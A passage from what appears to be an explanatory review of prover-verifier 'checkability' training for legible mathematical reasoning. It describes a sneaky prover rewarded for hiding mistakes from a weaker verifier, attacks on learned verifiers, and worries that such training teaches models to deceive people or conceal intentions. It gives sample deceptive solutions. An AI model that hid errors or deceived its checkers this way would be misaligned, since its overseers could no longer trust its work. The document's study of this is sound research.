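The other half starts from an equilibrium, where the verifier's loss must be zero. If the helpful prover gave a wrong solution to some problem, it could get a higher reward by switching to a correct one, so all of its solutions are correct. The verifier must then give them all a score of 1, or its loss would be positive. If some wrong solution had a score above 0, the sneaky prover would do best to send it or a wrong solution with a higher score, and the verifier's loss would again be positive. So every wrong solution has a score of 0.

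This half depends on the claim that the verifier's loss is zero at equilibrium, which the original proof treats as already known. Kim and Lee, who later gave a similar proof for their own version of the game, explain why the claim holds. A perfect classifier, which gives every right solution a score of 1 and every wrong one a score of 0, has zero loss, so a verifier that leads will also have zero loss at equilibrium. Anil and colleagues had likewise assumed that the verifier could choose a complete and sound rule.

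But a weak verifier may have no such rule available. In the extreme case, it can only give every solution the same score v. With the usual logarithmic loss, its average loss is −½ log v − ½ log(1 − v), because the helpful prover sends right solutions and the sneaky prover sends wrong ones. The best choice is v = ½, which gives a loss of about 0.69. This is an equilibrium, but the verifier can't tell any right solution from a wrong one. The theorem doesn't apply to this verifier, and the example doesn't show how much a verifier of intermediate ability could achieve.

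A perfect classifier also doesn't need the prover's reasoning. If it knew all the answers, it could read only the last line. The prover could then answer the question about Shawna's father with just "45", and the pair would still be complete and sound. The theorem doesn't limit the verifier's ability to solve problems. In the experiments, the verifier can't solve the problems reliably without the prover's working, and the hope is that this will lead the prover to show it.

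The assumption about provers is also unrealistic. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that real language models can't implement every possible function and that they choose their words partly at random. The theorem is best read as an argument that the incentives point in the right direction.

### Teaching the verifier to rank solutions

In the experiments, the verifier's score isn't a probability. It is a number V(x, z) that can be positive or negative, and the verifier learns it by comparing two solutions to the same problem. The method comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons in which the difference between two scores determines the probability that one item beats the other. The loss is:

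average of −log σ[(V(x, z₁) − V(x, z₂)) × sign(correct(x, z₁) − correct(x, z₂))] + λ × average of V(x, z)²

Here σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), which turns any number into a probability. The sign is +1 if only the first solution is right and −1 if only the second is, so the quantity in square brackets is positive when the verifier ranks the pair correctly. If both are right or both are wrong, the sign is 0 and the pair provides no training signal for ranking.

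The formula printed in the paper lacks the minus sign before the logarithm. The sign is needed because, according to the accompanying text, the verifier should minimise this loss by ranking right solutions above wrong ones.

Take four solutions to one problem, with these scores:

- A scores 2 and is wrong.
- B scores 1 and is right.
- C scores 0 and is right.
- D scores −1 and is wrong.

The verifier correctly ranked B above D, so the loss for that pair is −log σ(2), or about 0.13. It wrongly ranked A above B, so the loss for that pair is −log σ(−1), or about 1.31. Without the minus sign before the log, the two values would be −0.13 and −1.31, and minimising the loss would train the verifier to make as many such mistakes as possible.

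The term with λ keeps the scores centred near zero. Without it, the verifier could add 1,000 to all four scores and every comparison would stay the same. In preliminary experiments, Kirchner and colleagues found that cross-entropy loss, which judges each solution separately, led to much the same training dynamics. They chose comparisons for engineering convenience. Kim and Lee used cross-entropy when they reproduced the method.

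### Three ways to reward the prover

Kirchner and colleagues tried three rewards. The differences are easiest to see on the same four solutions.

**The signed relative reward** starts by subtracting the batch's mean score, which is 0.5 here, so the scores become 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. A solution with an above-average score earns its adjusted score if it fits the role, and minus that amount if it doesn't. Every other solution earns −1, whether right or wrong. (The full name is "signed relative convincingness".)

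**The correctness-gated reward** is the verifier's original score if the solution fits the role. Otherwise, it is a constant penalty of −2, which the researchers chose because it was lower than nearly all scores.

**The convincingness-only reward** is just the verifier's score. There are no roles, and the right answer doesn't affect the reward.

| Solution | Signed relative, helpful | Signed relative, sneaky | Correctness-gated, helpful | Correctness-gated, sneaky | Convincingness only |
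|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (score 2, wrong) | −1.5 | 1.5 | −2 | 2 | 2 |
| B (score 1, right) | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| C (score 0, right) | −1 | −1 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| D (score −1, wrong) | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

The correctness-gated reward satisfies both of the theorem's conditions as long as no score falls below −2. The signed relative reward violates them. In the helpful role, C and D both earn −1, even though C is right and D is wrong. A wrong solution with a score just above the mean would earn a reward only slightly below zero, which is higher than C's. Two right solutions with scores below the mean earn the same reward, even if one is more convincing.

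Kirchner and colleagues deliberately broke the conditions so that convincing the verifier took priority over fitting the role, and they report that training went better as a result. The rewards in the sneaky columns may explain why. Under the signed relative reward, a sneaky prover earns more for B (convincing but right) than for D (wrong but unconvincing), so it has a reason to keep writing convincing solutions while it learns to make them wrong. Under the correctness-gated reward, D earns more than B, so the prover gains immediately by writing almost anything wrong. In the experiments with that reward, the sneaky prover's accuracy did fall quickly, and its solutions became convincing more slowly.

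Rewarding the prover only for being convincing gives the highest reward to A, the wrong solution that the verifier scores highest. The researchers call this version "iterative goodharting", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when people aim for it. In each round, they trained the prover until its accuracy fell below 20%, then trained the next verifier on solutions from every stage of that decline. The decline generally started later in successive rounds, so the verifiers improved. But the researchers didn't find enough evidence that this version made solutions more legible to people.

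Kim and Lee later changed the signed relative reward for their version of the game. A solution receives a flat penalty of −2 if it doesn't fit the role, however convincing it is, or if its score is no higher than average. In the helpful role, only B would then earn a positive reward.

### What happens as training goes on

With the signed relative reward, both provers become steadily more convincing within a round. The helpful prover's accuracy also rises for most of the round. Eventually the sneaky prover finds wrong solutions that score at least as well as the helpful prover's correct ones, and the researchers then stop the round.

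The helpful prover's accuracy tends to drop towards the end of training. Kirchner and colleagues suspect this happens because one model plays both roles, so learning to give wrong answers in one role interferes with giving right answers in the other. Kim and Lee saw a similar decline in their reproduction, which used much smaller models from other families.

From one round to the next, the sneaky prover needs more and more training before it succeeds. OpenAI explains this by the changing mixture of solutions. Once a trick has worked, it becomes training material for the next verifier, and the next sneaky prover has to find another. The wrong solutions to the question about Shawna's father are an example:

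- In round 1, the sneaky prover worked out correctly that Shawna is 9, then wrote that 5 × 9 is 36.
- In round 3, it wrote that Shawna is 3 × 5 = 15 and her father 5 × 15 = 75.

A verifier could catch the mistake in round 1 by checking the multiplication. In round 3, every multiplication is right, but the solution uses 5 where the problem says Shawna is three times as old as Aliya. To notice this, the verifier has to compare the solution with the question.

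Some of the published examples don't fit this pattern. Early in round 1, a solution to a problem about selling lemonade scored highly although it was mostly speculation about the seller's motives. Late in round 3, another high-scoring solution still included the false claims that November has 11 days and that 28 − 11 is 14.

According to OpenAI, training ends when the sneaky prover can no longer convince the verifier with wrong solutions. The paper describes more varied practice, with some experiments running for a fixed number of steps per round. Kim and Lee's reproduction did end because the sneaky prover couldn't keep up. They stopped in round 4, when it still hadn't matched the helpful prover's scores after eight passes through the data. They had even given it the right answer to each problem so that it could avoid giving it, because training was too slow otherwise.

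### When the verifier learns style

As in the 2021 game, a verifier may learn to rely on an accidental pattern in the prover's solutions, and having two roles makes this more likely. If the helpful prover began every solution with "First" and the sneaky prover with "Let's", a verifier could get most labels right from the first word alone.

Using equal numbers of right and wrong solutions doesn't prevent this, because most of the right ones still come from the helpful role and most of the wrong ones from the sneaky role. Balancing right and wrong solutions within each role would break the link between role and correctness. But by the end of a round, fewer than 10% of the sneaky prover's answers may be right, leaving few to balance against the wrong ones.

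To measure the problem, Kirchner and colleagues took a copy of the prover every 400 training steps and had it write solutions in both roles. For each copy, they trained a very small model, the discriminator, to tell which role had produced a solution. They report its performance as an AUC, the probability that it ranks a random solution from one role above a random solution from the other. An AUC of 1 means the discriminator separates the roles perfectly, and 0.5 means it does no better than chance.

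With the signed relative reward, the AUC rose to nearly 1 by the end of the first round but stayed near 0.5 throughout the last. With the correctness-gated reward, the two roles remained easy to separate in every round. The amount of training the sneaky prover needed to succeed also did not rise consistently under that reward. It fell between rounds 1 and 3 and began to rise again only from round 5. The researchers hypothesize that the two roles quickly adopt different styles, and that the verifier learns little about correctness from solutions that a tiny model can tell apart by style.

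This explanation fits both results, but the researchers didn't test it directly, for example by rewriting all the solutions in one style and training a verifier on those. They also admit they may not have found the best settings for the correctness-gated reward. The low AUC in late rounds could also be because the sneaky prover takes longer to start writing wrong solutions in those rounds, so for much of the time both roles may be writing similar, correct ones. An AUC of 0.5 for a very small discriminator also doesn't rule out differences that a larger verifier could use.

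The convincingness-only reward avoids this shortcut because a single prover with no roles writes both the right and the wrong solutions. But the prover's style may still change as its accuracy falls, and the verifier could learn to recognise the change.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Checkability training labels solutions by their final answers alone. Cobbe and colleagues, who labeled solutions the same way in 2021, warned that some would reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. They also found that a small verifier could be surprisingly useful to a much larger model, which suggested to them that the verifier might be relying on rough rules of thumb instead of checking thoroughly.

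Later researchers have studied how models reach right answers by bad reasoning. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) sorted 131 examples from a small model, which had been rewarded only for its final answers, into six types. The most common type, with 34 examples, was applying an operation without checking that it was allowed, such as dividing by x when x might be zero. Another 22 relied on numerical coincidence, such as crossing out the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4. In 21 cases, the right result appeared without explanation after some confused steps. The researchers call these "miracle steps" and suspect that the model often remembered the answer from pretraining. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes similar jumps, along with unjustified assumptions, miscalculations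 and misread notation.

Stronger models make these mistakes too. Mang and colleagues gave leading models of 2025 a set of 32 questions that the small model had answered correctly only through faulty reasoning. They found faulty reasoning behind 4 of 29 right answers from GPT-5 and 12 of 25 from OpenAI's smaller o4-mini. These questions were chosen to be troublesome, so the rates would be lower on ordinary ones. Most of the questions in the study also came from mathematics competitions, and nobody has reported how often faulty reasoning led to right answers in checkability training. It may happen less often there, because the problems are short and the prover has to explain each step.

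When a flawed solution does reach the right final answer, the game doesn't correct it. The verifier learns that the solution is correct, and the helpful prover earns a reward for writing more like it. The sneaky prover doesn't expose the weakness either, because its instructions and rewards favour wrong final answers. If it writes "cross out the sixes" and arrives at 1/4, the program counts the solution as right, so the solution doesn't fit the sneaky role. The verifier therefore never sees such a flaw labelled as wrong.

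The labels also don't show where a mistake is. In an example from Kim and Lee's version of the game, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the question is how many it lent in total. The sneaky model answered 126, which is 3 × 42. Its written calculations are all correct, but it never added yesterday's 42 to get 168. The solution is labeled wrong as a whole, so the verifier has to learn the reason from other examples.

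In *SPC*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied the game to single steps of a solution. A "sneaky generator" rewrites a correct step as a wrong one, and a critic tries to spot the error. The winner receives a reward of 1 and the loser −1. To label steps without asking people, the researchers had a language model finish the solution from both the original step and the altered one, several times from each. They used the pair only if at least 75% of the attempts from the original step reached the right answer and none of the attempts from the altered step did.

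After two rounds of this game, the critic's accuracy on ProcessBench, a test of finding errors in reasoning, had risen from 70.8% to 77.7%. Unlike Kirchner and colleagues, Chen and colleagues didn't train a helpful prover, so their results concern finding errors, not writing clearer solutions. Their method also still depends partly on final answers, because an altered step counts as wrong only if it prevents the model from reaching the right answer. The game discards errors that don't change the final answer, so the critic could learn about those only from the human-labelled steps used to train it before the game.

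## How hard is the trained verifier to fool?

Checkability training trains the verifier against only one kind of opponent, the sneaky prover. When that prover stops succeeding, the verifier may have learned to recognise mistakes in general, or the prover may have had too little training to find the mistakes the verifier would still miss. Kirchner and colleagues therefore attacked verifiers from successive rounds in several other ways.

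### Why researchers can only estimate soundness

A verifier is sound only if it rejects every wrong solution that a prover could write, so one successful attack proves that it is unsound. Nobody can test every wrong solution, so a verifier could still be unsound even if every attack tried so far has failed.

Random wrong solutions are a weak test of how hard a verifier is to fool. Suppose a verifier accepts one wrong solution in a thousand. If researchers test it on 1,000 random wrong solutions, there is a 37% chance that it will reject them all. But a prover that writes 10,000 wrong solutions will produce, on average, about ten that the verifier accepts. Reinforcement learning can then increase that number by training the prover to write more solutions like the ones that were accepted.

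Hammond and Adam-Day worked out when training a verifier for low average error also keeps its worst-case error low. This requires enough data, and the worst error on the training examples has to be close to the worst error on all possible questions. The verifier with the lowest average error also has to have a worst-case error nearly as low as any verifier could achieve. They note that these conditions don't always hold, and they warn against treating their methods as a guarantee of safety.

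One experiment with computer code was designed to measure something closer to the worst case. The experiment ran the exchange ten times for each piece of code and counted the pieces that the verifier misjudged every time. A verifier that makes occasional random mistakes will rarely get the same piece wrong all ten times, so this method picks out code it reliably misjudges. The count still covers only the code in the test set.

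Kirchner and colleagues compare verifiers by how well each resists the same attacks, and they expect this comparison to approximate soundness more closely as the attacks become more varied. They used black-box attacks, which use the verifier's scores but not its internal workings. They say a fuller evaluation would add common black-box attacks and common white-box attacks, in which the attacker can also inspect the network.

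### Attacks by a separate sneaky prover

The sneaky prover's slower success in later rounds suggests that the verifier is improving, but because one model plays both roles, the delay could also come from a conflict between them. To separate these explanations, Kirchner and colleagues trained new provers that played only the sneaky role. They attacked verifiers of different sizes from five rounds of training, using each of the three rewards for a different purpose:

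- The signed relative reward is the one used in the main training, so this attack tests whether the shared weights caused the delay.
- The correctness-gated reward tests whether the verifier can resist a prover that learned in a different way.
- The convincingness-only reward tests what happens when a prover pursues high scores and nothing else.

With the first two rewards, an attack counted as successful when 95% of the prover's solutions were wrong and those wrong solutions scored as highly, on average, as the helpful prover's correct ones from the same round. The convincingness-only attack counted as successful when the prover's accuracy fell below 20%, as in training with that reward. The researchers recorded how many training steps each attack took.

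The attacks generally took longer against verifiers from later rounds, and larger verifiers were harder to exploit. After round 0, none of the attacks succeeded within 8,000 steps against verifiers with 1/100 of the prover's pretraining compute. Verifiers with 1/1,000 of the prover's compute remained exploitable by both the signed relative attack and the convincingness-only attack until round 4. The main training run used a verifier of this smaller size, so people later judged solutions from provers trained against the more exploitable kind.

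The number of steps is best read as a measure of how much compute someone would need to train a prover that fools the verifier, and Kirchner and colleagues interpret the increase this way. But an attack that has failed after 8,000 steps might succeed after 9,000, or sooner with a better training method. The number also depends partly on the helpful prover, because two of the attacks have to match its scores. If the helpful prover becomes more convincing, those attacks need higher scores to succeed, even against the same verifier.

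Kim and Lee saw a similar trend with small open models. Their sneaky model needed more steps in the second round than in the first, and they concluded that the verifier had become more robust. But they plotted only two rounds, and one model again played both roles, so shared weights could also explain the trend.

### Choosing the best of many solutions

Kirchner and colleagues also tested whether the verifier could pick a correct solution from a group of n, half of them right and half wrong. The verifier scored all n, and the researchers checked whether the highest-scoring solution was correct. Random guessing would succeed half the time for any n.

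Large groups of solutions are a good way to find a verifier's rare mistakes. Suppose a verifier ranks solutions perfectly, except that it scores one in a hundred wrong solutions above every right one. With n = 2, one right and one wrong, it will choose the wrong solution 1% of the time. With n = 200, the group contains 100 wrong solutions, so the chance that at least one is scored too high, and the verifier chooses a wrong solution, is about 63%.

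For this test, the researchers sampled up to 2,560 solutions to each problem from each round's helpful prover. They used only problems with enough right and wrong solutions to form a group with equal numbers of each. This balance keeps a later verifier from looking better just because the later prover is right more often. The verifiers still did better in later rounds.

This result supports the attack tests but is weaker evidence of soundness than they are. The wrong solutions came from a prover whose task was to solve the problems correctly, so they don't include the best attempts to fool the verifier. Each verifier also judged solutions from its own round, so some of the improvement may come from changes in the prover's writing rather than better judgement by the verifier.

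### How much weaker should the verifier be?

Kirchner and colleagues varied the gap in ability by changing the verifier's size while keeping the prover the same.

| Verifier's compute as a share of the prover's | Result of training |
|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Unstable training; weak provers with hard-to-follow solutions |
| 1/1,000 to about 1/60 | Much the same pattern of training throughout |
| Equal | Accurate provers with hard-to-follow solutions; no gain in the verifier's robustness over the rounds |

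With the smallest verifier, the solutions could be bizarre. Asked about the age of Shawna's father, who is 45, one prover began with a long series of promises to introduce "useful concepts", then started counting in dollars, claimed that 3 × 5 is 190, and concluded that "he paid a total of 385 dollars". The researchers suggest that a verifier this limited may be unable to check solutions at all, in which case the prover's score would not depend on whether its solution made sense.

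With an equal-sized verifier, Kirchner and colleagues suspect a different problem. If the two models are very similar, the sneaky prover can more easily simulate and exploit the verifier's mistakes. That could explain why the verifier stopped becoming more robust, but it doesn't obviously explain why the solutions were hard to follow. A verifier as capable as the prover may not need a clear explanation, because it can often work out the answer itself. The researchers didn't test either idea. Their result also concerns improvement between rounds, so it doesn't show that an equal-sized verifier is easier to fool than a small one to begin with.

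The researchers acknowledge that poor settings could have caused both failures. The main setting they adjusted was the share of training solutions that came from each earlier round. For the signed relative reward, they tuned this share with a verifier at 1/1,000 of the prover's compute and used the same value for every other size. So it is not very surprising that training worked near that size, and the table doesn't establish a general rule about the best gap between prover and verifier.

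The convincingness-only version of training gave roughly similar results. The researchers tuned the setting separately for this version, but again at only one size. Verifiers with between about 1/330 and 1/100 of the prover's compute benefited most from repeated rounds, while smaller ones and one equal in size to the prover benefited less. The researchers also attacked some of these verifiers with the other two rewards. The verifiers' resistance to these attacks sometimes improved over the rounds and sometimes didn't, so a verifier that has learned to resist one kind of attack may remain vulnerable to another.

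### Do similar models share blind spots?

The equal-sized verifier came from the same model family as the prover, so the two were similar in more than ability. Later research has examined whether similar models miss the same mistakes.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) studied 37 models that both solved problems and checked solutions. When models checked their own work or that of a model in the same family, better solvers were more likely to accept a wrong solution. This tendency fell slightly when they checked another family's work.

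Lu and colleagues measured the benefit of checking as "verifier gain", the share of accepted solutions that are right minus the share of all solutions that are right. If 60% of a solver's solutions are right and 80% of the accepted ones are, the gain is 20 percentage points. Gains were smallest when models checked their own solutions and largest when they checked solutions from other model families. Gains also fell as the solver's and verifier's solutions became more alike. But the study used general-purpose models without training them to verify, and the solutions weren't designed to fool the verifiers.

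In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found that a judge can favour a similar model over a better one. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rated 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, where the researchers knew the right answers, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%. All nine judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers allowed for differences in accuracy.

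Choosing a verifier from a different company than the prover may help, but it doesn't make the two models' errors independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) looked at questions with four possible answers that two models had both got wrong. On average, the models gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked their wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

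Models also make correlated errors on other tasks. According to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and a different kind of automated judge, including with more expensive versions. The cause is unclear from its data, but possibilities include shared training and reading instructions too literally.

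A second verifier is much less useful if its errors are correlated with the first's. If two verifiers each accept 10% of wrong solutions and their errors are independent, both will accept 1% of wrong solutions. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both will accept 5.5%.

These findings are consistent with the suggestion that an equal-sized verifier from the same family does poorly against a sneaky prover, but they don't confirm it, because nobody in these studies trained a prover to exploit the shared mistakes. A direct test would be to change the verifier's family, keep its size fixed, and check whether it became more robust from round to round.

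### Other learned verifiers under attack

Researchers have also tested many other verifiers, mostly ones that weren't trained against a sneaky prover. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, reports that verifiers based on language models tend to accept too many answers. On one set of mathematics problems, such a verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong solutions and rejected 16.2% of right ones. There are exceptions, including a scoring model that accepted only 2.0% of wrong solutions but rejected 39.2% of right ones.

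The review also describes manipulations that require no mathematical skill. Across four models from 2024, these produced average false-acceptance rates from 6% to about 81%. Larger judges weren't reliably safer, which suggests that size alone doesn't protect a judge. Kirchner and colleagues found that larger verifiers were harder to exploit, but their verifiers had trained on wrong solutions written to deceive them.

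A verifier's accuracy on a fixed set of solutions also poorly predicts how it will perform when a prover trains against it. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) compared hand-written rules with language models as judges of mathematical answers. The language models were more accurate on fixed sets but more vulnerable in reinforcement learning, where rewards could rise without the answers improving. Verifiers that directly output a score resisted this much better than ones that write out a judgement. This is encouraging for checkability training, whose verifier only gives a score.

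Hand-written checkers can also be fooled. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) put realistic bugs into simple checking programs and found that the resulting errors were exploitable. A programmer can find and correct the faulty line in such a program, whereas the usual remedy for a learned verifier is more training on the successful attack, as in checkability training.

### How the sneaky solutions changed

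As the verifier improved, the sneaky prover's mistakes became fewer and better hidden. In one problem, John takes three exams in a total of three hours. The first lasts 45 minutes and the second twice as long, so the third must last 45 minutes. A sneaky solution from late in round 0 correctly doubled 45 to get 90, but then added 45 and 90 to get 110, converted three hours into 150 minutes, and subtracted 110 from 150 to get 33. The verifier gave it a high score.

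A sneaky solution from late in round 3 is much better. Tom and Jerry want to paint three rooms of 600, 300 and 250 square feet. A gallon of paint costs $50 and covers up to 400 square feet, and they will split the cost equally. The solution runs as follows:

1. The total area is 600 + 300 + 250 = 1,150 square feet.
2. They need 1,150 ÷ 400 = 3.25 gallons, which means buying 4.
3. Four gallons cost 4 × $50 = $200.
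4. Each of them pays $100.

The mistake is in step 2. Dividing 1,150 by 400 gives 2.875, so three gallons are enough and each person should pay $75. The later steps follow correctly from the wrong number. If the prover had made a smaller error and written 2.9, it would still have rounded up to 3 and the final answer would have been right.

To see whether this pattern was general, Kirchner and colleagues had GPT-4 score the validity of small portions of the sneaky solutions. The average score rose over the rounds, but the score of the worst portion stayed very low. For example, if sound portions score 0.9 and flawed ones 0.1, reducing the flawed portions in a ten-part solution from four to one raises the average from 0.58 to 0.82, but the lowest score is still 0.1.

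The low minimum also means that GPT-4 could generally still find something wrong with the sneaky prover's solutions, even though the prover had learned to hide its mistakes from a much smaller model. These short arithmetic problems provide little evidence about the harder case, where everybody suspects an argument is wrong but nobody can find the flaw.

### Does the method train a deceiver?

Hammond and Adam-Day object to the approach on ethical grounds. The game depends on training a powerful prover, at least in part, to deceive a weaker verifier, and they worry that such training could lead to the manipulation of people as well. In a pilot study by Kirchner and colleagues, people also became worse at judging the sneaky solutions in later rounds, which gives this concern some support.

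Kirchner and colleagues suggest that the sneaky prover could supply flawed solutions for training critics. They didn't train a critic themselves, but Chen and colleagues' critic improved after being trained against a generator of false steps. One drawback is that the labels don't show where the mistake is, so somebody would still have to find the division error in the paint problem before a critic could learn to point to it.

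Better critics would be valuable, but the prover itself would still pose a risk. Because the two provers share weights, a company that released the helpful one would also release a model rewarded for hiding mistakes when told to. The researchers did not test whether this skill extends beyond school mathematics. They do warn more broadly that training a chain of thought to score well with a verifier could encourage a model to hide its intentions.

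On the other hand, leaving out the sneaky role doesn't remove the incentive to deceive. The convincingness-only prover learned to write high-scoring wrong solutions without it, and any system that learns from an imperfect judge can do the same. The sneaky role at least produces labelled examples of such solutions deliberately, so the next verifier can learn to reject them. A cautious developer could train the sneaky prover as a separate model, as Kirchner and colleagues did for their attacks, and never release it. This would require more computing power, but the model people used would not have been trained to deceive.

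## Do the solutions also become easier for people to check?

In checkability training, the prover had to convince a small language model, the verifier, and no human judges took part. Kirchner and colleagues hoped that people would also find the prover's solutions easier to check, and tested this afterwards. The prover was never rewarded for persuading people, so it had no direct way to learn their weaknesses. This makes people's verdicts a fairer test than the verifier's scores.

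### The main study

In the main study, 75 contractors judged solutions to GSM8K test problems. The solutions came from the starting model, a prover trained only to get correct answers (after 3,000 and 7,000 training steps), and the helpful prover at the end of each round. Each contractor saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from each source, so guessing would give an accuracy of about 50%.

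The contractors had 45 seconds to decide whether an entire solution was valid, without using paper, a calculator, a chatbot or the internet. If they ran out of time, they guessed. The researchers warned them that they might not finish reading and that "this is by design".

In one sample task, the goal is to find the total weight of a container with five animals in it. The solution reaches the right answer, 260 pounds, but it includes the statement "the pink frog is a green toad" and splits the final sum into five separate additions. Contractors were supposed to overlook clumsy language like this and judge the mathematics. The question and solution together come to about 250 words and numbers, which is a lot to check in 45 seconds.

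The researchers paid contractors for completing tasks, whether or not their verdicts were right, and gave them no feedback. Nobody worked for more than four hours, to limit the effects of practice and tiredness. The researchers excluded four contractors who did no better than chance. They collected 15,983 judgements, a little over 200 per person.

### Legibility was preserved, not raised

The contractors could reliably tell the starting model's right solutions from its wrong ones. This model had trained on human-written derivations, so its style was fairly familiar.

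When the researchers rewarded the prover only for right answers, the contractors became slower and less accurate at checking its solutions. The solutions grew longer because the prover solved each problem in several ways, and later they became largely unintelligible. According to OpenAI, people made nearly twice as many errors on highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones. The paper shows accuracies and times only in charts. Accuracy fell most on problems that the prover couldn't solve reliably, which are also the ones where people most need to check its work.

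With checkability training, the contractors became more accurate and faster with each round. By the end, they judged the helpful prover's solutions about as well as the starting model's, although the helpful prover solved substantially more problems. The word "improve" in the paper's title is therefore accurate relative to correctness-only training and earlier rounds, but not relative to the starting model. Since legibility rose over the rounds but only matched the starting model's at the end, the first rounds must have reduced it.

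OpenAI's example about Shawna's father shows how the style changed. The starting model answered in two sentences and calculated Shawna's age as 3² = 9, which is the right number but doesn't show the reason for it. By round 5, the helpful prover restated that Shawna is three times as old as Aliya before multiplying 3 by 3. The later solution looks easier to check, but it is also longer, and the contractors did about equally well on the two models' solutions overall.

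### What a 45-second verdict measures

Part of the fall under correctness-only training may come from length. A contractor who runs out of time halfway through a long solution has to guess, even if every sentence was clear. The main study used only one time limit, so its results can't separate the effect of confusing writing from the effect of length.

The choice of problems may also have affected the results. The researchers wanted to show people both a right and a wrong solution to each problem, so in each round they left out the problems, about a third, for which 128 attempts produced only right or only wrong solutions. As a prover improves, more of the easy problems drop out, so people may be judging it on harder ones. This could exaggerate the fall for the correctness-only prover, which was the most accurate. For the helpful prover, it would reduce the measured improvement, so the real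 improvement may have been larger.

The contractors judged whole solutions, but the program that labeled them right or wrong checked only the final answer. A contractor who rejected a solution because it reached the right number through a false step would presumably have counted as mistaken.

A more serious limit is that all the wrong solutions in the main study were accidental mistakes by models trying to find the right answer, and none came from the sneaky prover. The results therefore can't show whether people could resist a prover that was trying to deceive them.

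Most adults could also solve grade-school problems themselves if they had a few minutes. The time limit makes them artificially weak, much as the small windows did for the verifier in the 2021 experiments. But extra time may not help much when someone is checking a proof they could never have found.

People make many mistakes on such problems even without a time limit. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gave each of 125 American undergraduates ten solutions to GSM8K problems, nine of which contained a planted error. Students who read the solutions as ordinary text judged 73.5% of them correctly and took 64.7 seconds on average, well over Kirchner and colleagues' limit.

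Other students saw the same reasoning in an interactive format. One version highlighted the important numbers and showed one step at a time, another set the steps out like a computer program, and a third drew them as a diagram.

| Format | Correct verdicts | Found the wrong step | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 s |
| Highlighted steps | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 s |
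| Program-like steps | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 s |
| Diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 s |

A student who rejected every solution without reading it would have scored 90%, so the share who found the wrong step is the better measure. It also shows the larger gain. The differences in time between formats were not statistically significant. (The paper also gives an identical test statistic for accuracy, error location and time, which looks like a copying mistake, so its significance tests deserve some caution.)

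If these results hold up, a good part of legibility depends on how a solution is displayed. Switching from ordinary text to a diagram improved verdicts by about 12 percentage points and error-finding by about 19, without retraining a prover. The same display might also help people check a helpful prover's solutions. But a diagram can't fix a solution whose steps don't make sense, which was the problem with correctness-only training.

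### The pilot study

Kirchner and colleagues had run an earlier pilot with 10 contractors, who had one minute per solution. It is the only source for three of their findings about people:

- Contractors judged the sneaky prover's solutions fairly well at first, but their accuracy fell over the rounds.
- They did not become significantly better at judging solutions over three rounds of training that rewarded the prover only for being convincing.
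- They had difficulty with solutions from a prover whose verifier was as large as itself.

The researchers call this pilot potentially flawed because the contractors judged the rounds in order over about a month. If they got better with practice, the real fall on sneaky solutions was steeper than the measured one. If they got tired or bored, that caused some of the fall. Tiredness could also have hidden a real improvement in the second finding. The main study avoided this problem by assigning solutions at random.

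The fall in people's accuracy on sneaky solutions is less well supported than the gain on helpful ones, though the paper's abstract presents the two as equals. This matters because the sneaky result is the nearest thing to a test of soundness with human judges. If it is right, the training made the verifier harder to fool while making the sneaky prover better at fooling people. Both could happen because the verifier learned from each round's tricks, while the human judges received no such training and faced a more skilful sneaky prover each time.

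Kim and Lee judged the improvement in legibility by reading examples, and they list a study with human judges as future work. It would be quite easy to repeat this part of their study with the solutions in random order.

### Can a small model stand in for a person?

Kirchner and colleagues were surprised that legibility to a small model seemed to carry over to people. They used small models for practical reasons. Small models are cheaper than people, researchers can vary their size, and people may not be able to give enough useful feedback on very advanced systems. None of these is a reason to expect small models and people to agree as judges.

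One plausible explanation is that a small model and a person in a hurry can both do only a little work at each step. Neither can fill in four missing lines of algebra, so a prover that writes out each line helps both. The small model also learned from text that people wrote, so a solution that looks like an ordinary worked example is familiar to both.

Something about having to convince the verifier seems to have kept the helpful prover's solutions readable. The starting model's style can't be the whole explanation, because all the provers had the same small penalty for drifting from the starting model, and the correctness-only prover's solutions still became unintelligible.

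There is some evidence that reasoning legible to one weak model is also legible to others. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) cut off 84,396 chains of thought from 12 models at various points, gave the beginnings to weaker models, and measured how often the weaker models reached the right answer. The ranking of the 12 models stayed stable whichever weaker model read their reasoning, and leading open models ranked relatively low. But this measures how much a chain of thought helps another model solve a problem, and it could help a weaker model that can't tell whether it is correct. The study also didn't test human readers.

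Small models and people also check solutions differently. A verifier doesn't get bored by a long solution and has no deadline, so the prover is not directly penalized for length. People lose their place, skim, and give writers credit for sounding confident. In Kirchner and colleagues' results, training only for convincingness made verifiers harder to exploit but brought no clear benefit to people in the pilot.

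The researchers also point out that some conclusions are hard to justify in words to anyone. Most people can recognise a friend's face, for example, but would struggle to write down reasons that a stranger could check. Mathematics is unusual in having a long tradition of written justification, and a method that works there may help less where people rely on judgement they can't explain.

### What happens when people are the judges in training

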